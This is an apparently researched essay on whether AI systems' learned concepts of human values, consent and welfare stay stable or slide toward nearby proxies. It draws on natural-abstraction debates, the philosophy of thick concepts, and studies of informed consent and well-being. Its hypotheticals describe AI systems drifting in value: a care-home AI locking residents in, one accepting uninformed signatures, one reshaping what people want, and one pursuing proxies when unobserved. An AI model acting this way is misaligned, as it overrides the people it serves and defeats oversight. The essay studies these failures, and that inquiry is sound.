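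The step from branching patterns to values is the weakest. Anyone can check a description of a tree's branches against the tree, but it is less clear how to check a description of someone's values. In a later discussion, a participant pointed out that more than one combination of goals and reasoning ability fits a person's behaviour. A man who says he wants to survive but keeps driving may be bad at estimating risk, or he may want something more complicated than survival. Another participant answered that facts about evolution and the brain narrow the options. The first replied that those facts help only after one has decided how to infer what some creatures want from their behaviour.

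Wentworth told one reader that people's concept of human values is a natural summary of the heap of rules that evolution left them, and that it captures whatever can be learned from one person's values about the values of people far away. He wasn't claiming that the values themselves are an abstraction of anything. But if the concept contains only what distant people's values have in common, it may leave out a good deal that a particular person or culture cares about.

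### The things people care about

Wentworth later wrote that *Alignment By Default* had explained this badly. He endorses the claim that the inputs to human values, meaning the things people care about, are natural abstractions. He said the 70% figure had been for this claim and the natural abstraction hypothesis together, and raised it to at least 85%. He said he was agnostic about whether human values are also a natural abstraction. His main reason for doubt is that values differ so much between distant cultures.

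The revised claim helps explain how people can value things in the world. Someone who wants a tree in her garden wants an actual tree, not a convincing hologram. Trees don't appear in the laws of physics, but if "tree" is a natural abstraction, her wish is still about something definite that a very different mind could also identify.

It also fits the way people disagree. They argue about why liberty matters and how much safety to give up for it, but they couldn't argue about this unless they shared the concept of liberty. Similarly, two people with opposite tastes can agree on what food is.

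But this claim offers only partial protection against drift. We can write a person's values as a function

V(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ),

where each x is something the person cares about, such as liberty or safety, and V says how good a situation is overall. If the inputs are natural, learning should preserve the concepts for the x's, but the claim says nothing about V. An AI running a care home could keep excellent concepts of liberty and safety through every revision of its world model, and still come to lock the garden door because it gives more and more weight to preventing falls. Its concept of "doing well" would then cover different residents, even though none of the inputs had drifted.

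One suggested test of whether a concept is natural is whether people can grasp it from a few examples without a formal definition. Human values seem to pass this test, while evolutionary fitness, which people often misunderstand, may not. A critic replied that people also feel they know what an ideal voting rule would be like, but Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. The idea of what humanity as a whole values could likewise describe something that cannot exist.

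Wentworth thinks niceness and cooperation are more likely to be natural than human values as a whole, although he isn't very confident of this. He also accepts that they may be natural only in an environment made up mainly of human minds.

### Concepts that depend on the mind using them

In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, wrote that an AI is "utterly alien on a staggering scale" and doesn't build its thoughts from the concepts people use. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth interprets this as a rejection of the natural abstraction hypothesis and suggests that most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky follows from it.

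Yudkowsky's reply in the comments was less sweeping. He expects an AI's concepts to match ours fairly well for the purely predictive parts of the natural world, and wouldn't be surprised if the AI had distinct thoughts about electrons. He expects a worse match for concepts about possible actions, and the worst for what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend partly on the mind using them.

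His example is "easy to understand". Someone who calls a proof easy is partly describing the effort it took. An AI may have nothing that corresponds to effort, so it may have no reason to group problems this way. It might instead sort them by how well they respond to seven different kinds of method. Yudkowsky allowed that this concept might be general enough for an AI to have something similar. But he considers human values heavily reflective, and thinks most people fail to notice this because they project the boundaries of their concepts onto the world.

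Other participants tried to work out which concepts are reflective. One suggested that "appealing" is reflective and that "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" are not. Another disagreed about "marriage", because after a Catholic annulment and a civil divorce, a priest might say that the couple had never been married, while most other people would say that they had. A third argued that much of what people want is clearly reflective, because it concerns their own happiness or pain and their control over their own future. By contrast, a robot that wants to minimize the amount of blue in the universe needs to think about itself only if it is blue.

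We can treat "easy" as a relation between a task and a mind, since a problem that is easy for a mathematician can be hard for her son. People leave out the mind because they usually mean "easy for someone like us", but an AI that learned the concept could take it to mean "easy for me". A developer might tell a system to explain things in an easily understandable way before getting consent. If the system judged this by its own abilities, it would accept a signature on a 400-page contract that no patient could follow. The concept would have drifted harmfully, yet it could be quite natural for the AI.

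One reply to Yudkowsky is that human behaviour, like human values, depends on what goes on inside people. Predicting people therefore requires modelling their internals, and treating them as pursuing goals is an efficient way to do so. *Best arguments against the Natural Abstractions Hypothesis applying to human values?* calls it almost certain that a system trained to predict the whole internet would learn human value concepts.

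The participant who made this reply expected, with less confidence, that a good predictor would also model what people would come to value after more thought. This would help predict, for example, how a young cousin will turn out. It may help even when people fail to describe their ideals clearly, just as knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps a teacher predict students' mistakes. A sceptic objected that what people pursue is very different from what they say they value. The answer was that a predictor would track both, because how people describe themselves affects what they do.

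On this argument, a predictor has at least three separate concepts: what people pursue, what they say they value, and what they would value on reflection. Each should survive as long as it improves the forecasts. But prediction doesn't determine which of them a system's goals refer to, or stop the goals from moving from one to another, so we can't conclude that it protects human values.

Wentworth replied to Yudkowsky around the end of 2025. He agreed that an AI wouldn't use "easy to understand" the way people do. But he said that "easy for a human to understand" may be a natural concept for any mind that models humans, and that developers could use it if they don't expect the AI to care about it automatically. He also said that the first tasks he wants a strong AI to do look like hard science and engineering, which shouldn't require many reflective concepts.

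His current plan, described in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, is for researchers to look through an AI's internal concepts for a good target and then redirect the AI's search for solutions toward it. A commenter objected that love, humour and probably consciousness are less natural for an AI than for people, and that how human values develop with further thought depends on how human minds work. Another commenter replied that giving an AI a human-like mind would help it form such concepts but wouldn't help anyone direct it toward them.

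### Does better prediction require different concepts?

Even if predictors need a model of human values today, a much better predictor might replace that model. One participant in the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* argued that the human picture of the world has some prediction error, and that predicting with far less error requires a different picture. He compared people to a four-year-old who thinks governments do bad things because they contain evil people. An adult can follow the child's reasoning without using it to understand politics. In the same way, an AI could predict how people would score any outcome and still have goals that refer to entirely different concepts.

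This argument is stronger for gases than for people. *The Plan − 2025 Update* notes that chaotic collisions in a gas soon leave even a superintelligence with only the energy, volume and number of particles to predict from, so a better mind would gain nothing from finer concepts. But people have memories, and a remark at breakfast can affect what someone does twenty years later. A predictor with enough detail about a person's brain could therefore do better than one that knows only the person's values. It might still keep the concept of values to save computation, as engineers keep classical mechanics, but this depends on how much capacity it has.

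Wentworth illustrates the extreme case with an AI that models the world as quantum fields. It could pass an exam by simulating the physical behaviour of the grader, without thinking about what the questions mean. Another participant doubted that this matters, since such an AI could surely work out what people mean by "company" or "accept" when they give it instructions. Wentworth replied that the AI would still understand its goal in its own terms, which could diverge from human ones in unfamiliar situations.

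He doesn't expect real systems to work like this, but he gives a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about alien concepts. If so, he thinks almost every technical approach to alignment fails, including training an AI to follow instructions. Another commenter argued that an AI with completely alien concepts couldn't read human science either, and would have to rediscover it through slow experiments. This is a good objection to the idea that an AI trained on human books would find them unintelligible, but it doesn't rule out an AI that understands the books and thinks in other terms.

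### When there is nobody to predict

A concept that a system keeps in order to predict people will change when they do. If the system persuades people to want things that are easier to provide, an accurate model of what they value will change too, and its forecasts won't reveal that anything has gone wrong.

The problem is harder when nobody is present. Suppose training rewards the quantum-field AI for matching a philosopher's judgments. While the philosopher is in the room, the AI can predict those judgments correctly in any terms. But it might have learned to predict sound waves in one part of the room, or the contents of the computer memory that stores the philosopher's answers. Once the philosopher leaves, the sound waves and the memory still exist but no longer have anything to do with moral philosophy. The participant who gave this example concluded that the AI would then be pursuing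 some mathematical function that no human would recognize as valuable.

His opponent replied that training on text would give the AI practice at reading a person's opinions out of a physical model, so it should become good at it. It could then simulate the philosopher whenever it needed an answer. He also saw the problem as an ordinary failure to generalize, which developers look for by testing an AI on data kept out of training. The answer was that no such data exist here, because a test can compare the AI's prediction with what the philosopher said, but not with what the philosopher would have said about a situation that no human ever judges.

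A system that has learned a reusable model of human judgment can apply it to an empty room, and limited capacity somewhat favors learning such a model over a separate rule for each microphone. But if someone is always present during training, "what the people here approve of" and "what people would approve of if they were here" always give the same answers. In an automated factory on the Moon, only the second still gives useful guidance, and no later prediction error would correct a system that had learned the first.

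The opponent suggested always keeping a person present, but people can't check every output of a widely used system before it takes effect. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* gives a reason to think nothing else could replace people in this role. It compares values to a fictional character, whom readers can learn about only through pages and screens. People learn about their values through the reward signals in their brains, and there is no separate physical object to examine. A system on the Moon could find new evidence about diamonds or trees by looking at them, but it would have to go back to people for new evidence about human values.

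## Do evaluative concepts have a pattern that an outsider could learn?

If new evidence about human values has to come from people, a learner will get much of it from how people use words such as "cruel", "kind" and "fair". People apply these words case by case and seldom define them. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who didn't share the speakers' values could learn such a word from its uses and apply it correctly to new cases.

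### Thick concepts

In *Thick Evaluation*, Kirchin (2017) compares two remarks about a woman named Maddy. Someone who hears that Maddy is bad learns that the speaker disapproves of her, but learns little about what she is like. Someone who hears that she is wicked learns more about how she probably behaves. Philosophers call "bad" a thin concept and "wicked" a thick one. Cruelty, selfishness, courage and tact are also thick, because each evaluates something and narrows down what kind of thing it is.

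Many philosophers have thought that a thick concept is a description with a verdict attached. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, gives the simplest version of this analysis, using "tactful" as the example:

x is tactful if and only if x is T, and x is good because it is T.

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare held, roughly, that "tactful" combines a description, T, that contains no evaluation with a claim that acts fitting T are good. If he was right, an outsider could learn T, ignore the claim about goodness, and apply "tactful" to the same acts as everyone else. An anthropologist with a good enough checklist could do this even if she saw no point in tact.

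### McDowell's outsider

John McDowell argued in 1981 that we have no reason to expect a checklist of ordinary features to pick out the acts a community calls cruel. He was arguing against Hare and J. L. Mackie, whom he read as holding that people project values onto a world that contains none. On that view, someone who calls an act cruel detects an ordinary feature of it and reacts with disapproval. An outsider could detect the feature without having the reaction, and so should be able to predict what the community will call cruel next, which McDowell found implausible.

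Most philosophers accept supervenience, the principle that two situations can't differ in value unless they also differ in some other way. McDowell pointed out that this doesn't imply that all cruel acts share some non-evaluative feature, because the principle doesn't require situations that get the same verdict to be alike in any other way. However many cruel acts we describe in neutral terms, there may be no neutral way to say why exactly those acts belong together. Shapelessness is the thesis that the things an evaluative concept covers have nothing in common that can be stated in non-evaluative terms.

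Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes examples from Margaret Little, another defender of the idea. It can be cruel to kick a dog, to tease someone who is easily hurt, or to overlook a friend when sending out party invitations, but a doctor who causes pain during a spinal tap isn't being cruel. Kirchin's example is a small child who badly wants some chocolate. Refusing her might be cruel, but it might be kind if the chocolate would rot her teeth. If someone has also just hurt her feelings, giving it to her might be kinder after all. It seems one could keep adding facts that reverse the verdict.

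McDowell claimed only to show that shapelessness is possible, and Roberts thinks nobody has a conclusive argument for or against it. The outsider's failure would be evidence for shapelessness only if no other view explained it equally well, and Roberts describes one that does. Suppose "tactful" means roughly "good because of certain features to do with concern for other people's feelings", without specifying the features. A fixed set of them might still make every tactful act good. An outsider could then find the pattern in principle, but it would be so hard to spot that she would almost certainly have to start asking what was considerate. On this view the outsider is very unlikely to succeed, and on McDowell's she can't, so watching anthropologists struggle wouldn't tell us which is right.

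Roberts mainly works out what philosophers have to accept if they think no analysis can split a thick concept into description and verdict. They have to accept shapelessness, and also that calling an act tactful evaluates it directly, without calling it good. Her examples make this fairly attractive. It can be tactful to slip out of a conversation unnoticed, or to stay and draw attention to oneself. Interrupting someone is usually impolite, but it can be tactful if the speaker is about to make an embarrassing mistake.

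Roberts also concludes that, if tact is shapeless, two acts can share all their own non-evaluative features and still differ in tact because of their surroundings. To guarantee the same verdict, the comparison would have to include the non-evaluative features of the whole world around each act. In practice a learner would rarely need that much, but a transcript of the interruption wouldn't be enough to tell whether it was tactful.

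### The argument from learning

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith defend the opposite view in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They start from how descriptive information changes moral judgments. Suppose we judge that someone was wrong to break a promise. Then we learn that breaking it saved a life, and decide that it was right. Later we learn that many more people died as a result, and return to our original judgment.

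Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out an argument by Jackson, Pettit and Smith and replies to it. People learn a word from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new ones. Jackson, Pettit and Smith think the best explanation is that the examples have something in common that people have learned to recognise. This common feature may be enormously complex, and it may be disjunctive, meaning that it takes the form "this or that". Ludwig Wittgenstein said that games have no one thing in common, only overlapping similarities. Suppose there are four games, and the first two share feature F₁, the middle two share F₂ and the last two share F₃. All four then have the disjunctive feature "F₁ or F₂ or F₃".

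The three philosophers add that words apply to things because of how the things are. Someone who defends abortion has to explain why she opposes infanticide, and someone who objects to contraception as unnatural has to explain why he doesn't object to glasses. If right actions had no descriptive features in common, it would be incredible that people managed to apply "right" so consistently.

Tsu defends moral particularism, the view that no set of principles can connect ordinary facts to moral verdicts. Particularists need shapelessness, the claim that right actions have no ordinary feature in common, because a shared feature such as maximizing happiness would supply a principle. Tsu argues that people may be able to apply a concept to new cases without having found anything common to all of them. In the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's experiments, people took longer to identify a penguin as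 a bird than they did a robin, which suggests that they had learned the features of typical birds. John Horty explains the same ability by defaults, such as "birds fly", which people set aside when they hear that a particular bird is a penguin. Tsu also cites Jay Garfield's argument that a pattern has to be short and clear for limited minds to learn it, although hardly anyone has tried to say what all games share.

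These replies somewhat weaken the claim that every learnable concept has a common feature, but they don't show that an outsider would fail to learn evaluative concepts. Prototypes and defaults are also patterns. A learner that stores examples of typical birds and a way of measuring similarity can classify new animals without caring about birds. Garfield's requirement also looks too strong, since people recognize their friends' faces without being able to say how.

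Tsu's example of jade is more effective. Jadeite and nephrite have different structures and chemical compositions, but people consistently call both "jade". Consistent use therefore doesn't require a shared nature. A concept can also be learnable without being a natural joint. A jeweller's apprentice can learn to recognize both minerals, but a chemical test that works on one may fail on the other. So even if the argument from learning succeeds, it shows only that moral words follow some pattern, which could be gerrymandered.

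Tsu adds that "similar" means little until someone says which similarities count. A learner that compared acts by the movements involved would treat kicking a dog as similar to kicking a football.

The reply closest to McDowell's view is that people who use a moral word share a form of life, which includes a sense of what is outrageous, funny or important. Tsu's example is an elderly man who dresses in bright costumes and dances for his even older parents. A Chinese observer would recognize this as filial piety. A foreigner could watch several such dances and notice what they had in common, but still have no idea why anyone would call them pious. If this is right, the pattern comes from how people respond to the acts, which need not share anything in themselves, but an outsider can study those responses too.

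### How many ways are there to be kind?

Kirchin asks how varied kindness would have to be for an outsider to fail to learn the pattern. If there were five ways to be kind, or 20,005, a patient outsider could list them all. So shapelessness requires infinitely many ways of being kind, not just infinitely many kind acts. Kirchin finds no support for this except cases like the chocolate, which persuade only people who already expect the variations never to run out. He concludes that the usual argument for shapelessness assumes what it should prove, though he agrees with McDowell that no analysis can split thick concepts into separate parts.

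Kirchin offers a weaker argument in its place. Even if an outsider had the complete list, she could never know that it was complete, so she would always have reason to doubt her next verdict. Ordinary speakers are fairly confident in their verdicts, which suggests that they aren't using such a list. He thinks this gives his side some support but doesn't settle the matter.

His outsider is seriously limited, however, because she only records the features of past cases. People don't learn the grammar of their language that way. There are infinitely many grammatical sentences, and children learn to produce new ones because a limited set of rules generates them. An infinite variety of cases therefore makes a concept unlearnable only if no manageable rule underlies them.

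The number of examples a learner needs depends on the rule for combining considerations. Suppose twenty considerations, such as tooth decay or hurt feelings, can each be present or absent. They can combine in 2²⁰ ways, or just over a million. If each consideration made an act kinder or less kind by a fixed amount, a learner would have to estimate about twenty numbers. If the verdict on each combination were unrelated to the verdicts on the others, the learner would have to see every combination. Children learn "kind" from far fewer examples than that, so either the rule is fairly simple or children rely heavily on something besides the examples, such as their own reactions to being hurt or comforted. A learner without those reactions might need many more examples, or a good model of the people who have them.

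### Concepts that outrun their descriptions

Väyrynen grants that evaluative words seem to "outrun" any neutral description of the things they cover, but argues that this has nothing to do with their being evaluative. It happens whenever we can't pick out the things a word covers without using the word itself. "Painful" seems to be like this, and philosophers have notoriously struggled to define even "horse" and "red" by necessary and sufficient conditions. Väyrynen also gives an example from biology, where deleting a gene may leave a body structure unchanged because other genes do the same job, while removing a small group of cells may badly disrupt the structure's development. The biologist's concept of the structure may therefore match no grouping of genes and cells.

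If Väyrynen is right, the lack of a definition in other terms doesn't prevent people or machines from learning a concept, since both learn to recognize horses. But cruelty seems closer to another of his examples, "painful", than to "horse". Unlike horses, painful things don't look alike, and people learn what they have in common partly by being in pain.

Väyrynen also thinks that many evaluative words have a perfectly good shape once we take context into account. An old bumblebee and an old redwood are not remotely the same age, but nobody concludes that "old" is mysterious. He treats "selfish" in a similar way, as preferring one's own happiness to a sufficiently larger gain for others. In symbols, someone is selfish in context c if she chooses a benefit of size s for herself over a benefit of size o for other people, and

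o − s > d꜀,

where d꜀ is the amount that the context allows. The allowance might be small at a family dinner and large in a business negotiation. Once the context fixes it, selfish choices have something in common that we can state without the word "selfish". "A good philosopher" is more complicated, because people weigh originality, clarity and rigour differently. But hiring committees do settle on weights, at least roughly, and a learner who knew the weights could predict a good many of their decisions.

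This formula seems to account for most of the ordinary variation in how people use such words, but it leaves the learner with two problems. First, the learner must work out how much selfishness a context allows, which may itself take evaluative judgment. Väyrynen leaves open how contexts fix such things in general. Second, the formula relies on the idea of a benefit. Roberts notes that philosophers who think thick concepts can't be split into descriptive and evaluative parts will probably count even "suffering" as evaluative. If they are right, analysing cruelty in terms of suffering, or selfishness in terms of happiness, only explains one evaluative concept by means of another. The question is then whether human welfare has a learnable pattern of its own.

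### Goodness as a cluster

Richard Boyd's work suggests that evaluative concepts do have a pattern that an outsider could learn. In *How to Be a Moral Realist*, Boyd (1988) defends the view that moral statements are true or false largely independently of our opinions, and that ordinary moral reasoning can often find out which. He considers the objection that if goodness is a natural property, "good" should have a naturalistic definition, which seems very implausible. His answer draws on the philosophy of science, where many philosophers think that we learn what a natural kind is by investigating it, not by reflecting on the meaning of a word.

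*The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* summarizes his positive proposal that goodness is a "homeostatic property cluster" made up of things that satisfy human needs, including love, friendship, health, control over one's own life, recreation, and the enjoyment of art and ideas. These goods tend to occur together because they support one another. Friends look after someone who is ill, for example, and a healthy person finds it easier to keep up friendships. "Homeostatic" refers to the way the cluster maintains itself, as a body maintains its temperature. Biological species are a familiar comparison. Tigers share a large set of traits because of common ancestry and interbreeding, but an animal can lack some of those traits, such as a fourth leg, and still be a tiger.

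On this view, good lives need not share any single feature, yet an outsider could discover the pattern by studying how people's lives go. Learning the cluster of goods also improves prediction, because each good is evidence about the others. If the goods are correlated strongly enough, a learner could estimate how someone's life is going from her medical records alone or from her letters to friends alone, which is roughly the redundancy that natural latents require. How strongly they are correlated is an empirical question.

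Boyd also has an account of how "good" comes to refer to the cluster. He holds that a word refers to a property if the property affects how people use the word in a way that tends, over time, to make what they say with it more nearly true of that property. Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons object with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth, in which a different property affects another community's use of moral words in this way, yet the two communities still seem to disagree about morality.

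The main weakness of the cluster is that it gives a learner clear answers only when the goods occur together. A comfortable prisoner may have excellent health and no control over his life. A drug might make lonely people cheerful without giving them friends. A learner can't work out how much health is worth giving up for friendship or control just from knowing that the three usually occur together. Boyd's proposal is also about goodness in general, and it isn't obvious that a similar mechanism holds together the acts that people call cruel or tactful.

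Finding the cluster also would not make a learner care about it. One challenge Boyd lists to his own position is that, if moral judgments are ordinary factual judgments, some "thinking thing" could be entirely rational and still find them irrelevant to its choices.

### What would make a concept unlearnable

A concept would be unlearnable if nothing connected its instances, whether in the acts, their surroundings or the people who judge them. McDowell thinks cruel acts have something in common, but that only someone with the right evaluative outlook can see it. The argument from learning is convincing against anyone who thinks there is no pattern at all, because without one children couldn't learn the word "cruel" and adults wouldn't agree about new cases.

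A very complex pattern can be learned, but the learner needs more examples and will make most of its mistakes on rare combinations of circumstances. It may correctly judge thousands of ordinary cases of refusing a child chocolate and still misjudge one in which the child is diabetic.

If the pattern is visible only from within an evaluative outlook, the learner has to share that outlook or simulate it. Kirchin says that an anthropologist who imagines herself in the insiders' place is becoming an insider, so her success wouldn't count against shapelessness. That is a fair rule for testing the thesis, but it gives a learner no reason to avoid simulating the outlook. An atheist historian can work out what a medieval congregation held sacred and use this to judge what its members would have called blasphemous, even in cases they never met, without thinking that blasphemy is wrong. A language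 model learns from what insiders write, including their quarrels and apologies, so it has far more evidence than an outsider who records only behaviour. Experiments are needed to show how well any model uses that evidence.

A learner that can predict insiders' judgments still hasn't learned which acts are cruel, because insiders make mistakes. Väyrynen points out that competent speakers can be wrong about which cases a word covers. Many schoolteachers in the past understood the word "cruel" and beat children without thinking the beatings were cruel. A learner that predicted their judgments without error would conclude that the beatings weren't cruel. To do better, it would have to work out what the teachers would have said if they had known more or listened to the children, and people disagree about which changes of mind count as improvements.

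## Would welfare and consent hold, or slide toward a nearby proxy?

A better concept of cruelty does not help a system predict what those schoolteachers wrote. Even a distinction that would improve its predictions may not be worth learning, because a learner with limited capacity has to leave out something else to store it. A value concept with a subtle boundary can therefore slide toward a similar but cruder one with almost no loss of accuracy.

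### The cost of a finer boundary

Statisticians have an exact version of this trade-off, called minimum description length. Imagine sending someone a set of data in as few bits as possible. You first send a hypothesis H, and then the data D in a code that takes advantage of the hypothesis. According to *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, the best hypothesis is the one that minimizes

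L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis in bits and L(D|H) is the length of the data once the receiver has the hypothesis. A more detailed hypothesis takes longer to send, so it wins only if it shortens the data by more than the difference. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) applies the same condition to the parameters of a neural network.

Suppose a learner has only the concept "said yes" (expressed agreement) and could replace it with valid consent, including the conditions that make an agreement invalid. Suppose also that the two concepts differ in 1 case in 1,000, and that later events always reveal whether an agreement was valid, because every invalid agreement leads to a complaint and no valid one does.

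A learner that only has the concept of expressed agreement must give a complaint the same probability, 0.001, after every yes. An outcome with probability p costs −log₂ p bits to encode, so the learner pays about 9.97 bits when a complaint comes and 0.0014 bits when none does. On average that is

0.001 × 9.97 + 0.999 × 0.0014 ≈ 0.0114 bits per case.

A learner that has the concept of valid consent, and can see the circumstances, predicts every complaint with zero loss. If the exclusions take an extra 1,000 bits to specify, saving 0.0114 bits per case offsets them after about 88,000 cases.

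| How often the two concepts differ | How often later events reveal an invalid agreement | Bits saved per case | Cases before a 1,000-bit boundary pays for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | always | 0.286 | about 3,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | always | 0.0114 | about 88,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 time in 10 | 0.0010 | about 1 million |
| any rate | never | 0 | never |

These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured how many bits the boundary of consent takes up in a real network. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random data, which a model can only memorize, and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that capacity, a boundary of 1,000 bits would fill about 280 parameters, and large models have many billions.

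A model's capacity is still limited. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorize every fact in Wikidata, a large public database. But a large language model's training data surely covers far more than 88,000 agreements, so the model has room for a rare distinction. The greater danger is that it misses a distinction that leaves no trace in its data, even if the difference is common.

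Networks don't literally minimize L(H) + L(D|H). *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* notes that this code is generally not the most efficient, and that for a neural network the total depends on how precisely you write down the parameters. In an alternative code, the learner predicts each item from the ones before it, and a boundary adds to the code length through the mistakes the learner makes while learning where it is.

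Some evidence suggests that real models favor compact concepts. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 language models with human judgments from classic psychology experiments, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories such as birds and furniture. The models' groupings matched the human categories well above chance. But most models' correlations with human judgments of typicality, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, were below 0.2. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress more aggressively than people do.

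That conclusion seems too strong. The team used an algorithm to find tight clusters in each model's internal space and then measured tightness in the same space, so the human categories could hardly have scored better. Their record of one model's training is fairly reassuring. The model reached 80% of its final agreement with human categories in the first 10% of training, and the agreement kept rising slowly while the network reorganized itself. But text contains a great deal of evidence about which things are birds, and consent and welfare are harder to observe.

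### Consent, part by part

Sommers's *Commonsense Consent* (2020) describes the standard philosophical account, on which people must consent knowingly, competently and freely. Otherwise they have merely assented. To consent knowingly, a person must be given the information and understand it, so valid consent requires information, understanding, competence and voluntariness, as well as a yes. The yes is easy to observe, but the other four vary a lot in how much evidence they leave.

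People treat disclosure as important to consent, and a consent form shows what a clinic disclosed. *Public attitudes towards consent for the donation of surplus frozen eggs* describes an experiment in which participants judged whether a woman had validly consented to give her eggs to research. The average rating on a seven-point scale was 4.87 when she had received no information, 5.79 when she had received broad information and 6.49 when she had received specific information. The likely proxy here is "the form mentioned it", which differs from being informed if the form is misleading or the doctor contradicts it.

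A successful lie leaves no trace until someone discovers it, and even then ordinary speakers often say that the victim consented. Sommers gave American survey respondents more than 20 stories in which one person lies to get another's agreement, and asked them to rate from 0 to 100 whether the victim had consented. The average rating was 67 when a surgeon lied about insurance coverage to a patient who would otherwise have refused the operation. It was 73 both when a researcher lied about the purpose of a study and when a seller lied to homebuyers about termites. In the most extreme story, in which a man lied about having HIV and infected his partner, the average was still 49.

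These results matter because a system that predicts ordinary speech will do better with a concept of consent under which someone can consent despite being lied to. If the developer meant the philosophers' concept, much of the plentiful evidence about deception in the data supports the wrong boundary between consent and non-consent.

The respondents still disapproved of lying, however. In a story about a man who lied about being married, they rated the woman's consent at 77 on average and the wrongness of his behaviour at 85. A system whose concept of consent ignored deception could therefore still avoid deceiving people, if it also valued honesty. The harm from sliding toward a proxy depends partly on whether the system's other values protect what the proxy leaves out.

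Expressed agreement and valid consent seem to differ most in how well people understand what they are agreeing to. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) pooled 103 studies of people who had joined trials, or whose children had. About 76% understood that they could withdraw at any time, but only 55% could name at least one risk. Only 52% understood randomisation, the use of chance to decide which treatment each patient gets. None of these figures had improved in 30 years.

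Other studies found less understanding. *The reality of informed consent*, a later review, concludes that only a small minority of patients clearly understood everything they had consented to. *Compliance with research ethics in epidemiological studies targeted to conflict-affected areas* reports that 26% of participants in a malnutrition survey in western Ethiopia knew the survey was research and 27% knew they could withdraw.

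Suppose that valid consent to a randomised trial requires understanding randomisation. Signing and consenting then differ in about 48% of cases, rather than 1 in 1,000. If later data always revealed the difference, a concept that separates the two would save almost one bit per patient, which would make up for the 1,000 bits needed to describe the boundary after about 1,000 patients. But patients who misunderstand randomisation sign the same form, come to the same appointments and take the same pills as those who understand it. The trial's ordinary records therefore look almost identical for both groups, and the concept saves close to zero bits on them.

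The misunderstanding shows when people talk. In interviews for *Trusting relationships between patients with non-curative cancer and healthcare professionals*, a staff member recalled patients who agreed to join a trial and then asked, "Which treatment are you going to pick for me?" How much people seem to understand also depends on how they are asked. Tam and colleagues found that people appeared to understand less when they had to explain the trial's purpose in their own words than when they chose from a list of answers. People questioned later were also less likely to name a risk, perhaps because they had forgotten it. A learner that saw only late or multiple-choice answers would have a poor record of what people understood when they signed, and would probably learn "signed after an explanation" instead of consent.

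Competence leaves more evidence, such as the dates of birth and diagnoses in files and the odd messages drunk people tend to write. Sommers notes that the public largely agrees with the law that incapacity invalidates consent, so ordinary usage supports the boundary too. The nearby proxy, "an adult with no relevant diagnosis", is usually right, but it fails for an elderly woman who is lucid in the morning and confused at night, because her file is the same at both times.

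An open threat leaves a clear record that consent wasn't voluntary, and people have plenty to say about such threats. In *Research participants' perception of ethical issues in stroke genomics and neurobiobanking research*, one participant explained free consent by saying that "nobody is forcing you to do it". Quiet pressure is much harder to detect. Tam and colleagues suggest that some patients in developing countries may not dare to refuse a trial because they fear their doctor's disapproval. Such a patient just says yes, which fits the nearby proxy for voluntary consent, "nobody threatened her and she didn't object".

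Philosophers also disagree about which influences make a choice involuntary. *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* argues from two cases that three proposed conditions for voluntary consent may be neither necessary nor sufficient. In one case, adapted from clinical practice, a woman with early cervical cancer refuses surgery that would almost certainly cure her. She feels well, and she doesn't trust her doctor because he is black. Experts label such cases differently, so a learner can't get a precise boundary between voluntary and involuntary choices from their writing.

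Prediction-driven learning seems likely to preserve competence and freedom from open threats, but to replace understanding and freedom from quiet pressure with nearby proxies. A language model has an advantage over a system trained only on hospital records because its training data also includes essays on medical ethics and reviews like the one by Tam and colleagues. It can't predict those texts well without a concept of consent that requires understanding, so the full concept will probably exist somewhere in the model. But applying that concept to a particular signature takes evidence that the patient's file usually lacks. A value feature that developers train on such files could easily track expressed agreement instead of consent, even though the model can explain the difference.

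### Welfare under three theories

Consent has a standard definition, but philosophers disagree about what "welfare" refers to. Hedonists think a life goes well if it contains more pleasure than pain. Desire theorists think it goes well if the person living it gets what they want. Objective-list theorists think some things, such as friendship and creative achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

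Margolis, Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical Relationships Among Five Types of Well-Being*, measured how closely the different kinds of welfare correlate. They surveyed about 1,200 people, mostly British and American, with a separate questionnaire for each kind. To measure desire fulfilment, for example, they asked people to list the six things they wanted most in life and rate how far they were fulfilling each one.

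After correcting for measurement error, the team found that mood correlated at 0.79 with life satisfaction and 0.71 with desire fulfilment. It correlated at 0.62 with flourishing, which covered things such as creative achievement, and at 0.50 with a more worldly list of wealth, beauty, sex and status.

These are high correlations for psychology, but they leave room for a lot of disagreement. If the scores follow a bell curve, two measures with correlation r put a share

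arccos(r) / π

of people above average on one and below average on the other. That is about 21% for mood and life satisfaction, 25% for mood and desire fulfilment, 29% for mood and flourishing, and 33% for mood and the worldly list. At 21%, a 1,000-bit distinction would pay for itself after about 1,350 people if later data always showed where the two measures parted.

One underlying factor accounts for roughly 72% of the variation across the five measures. This fits the idea that good things in life form a cluster, and it means a learner could predict a lot with the single concept "generally doing well". But every score was self-reported, and Margolis and colleagues point out that a cheerful person may give high answers to everything. Some of the agreement may therefore be an artefact, and the real gaps between the kinds of welfare could be wider.

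If hedonism is right, there is plenty of evidence about welfare, because people constantly write about how they feel. The likely proxies are life satisfaction and looking cheerful, which the care-home residents do because they are eager to please. Margolis and colleagues imagine a monk who whips himself and is completely satisfied with his painful life. A system that had slid from pleasure to satisfaction would rate his welfare as very high.

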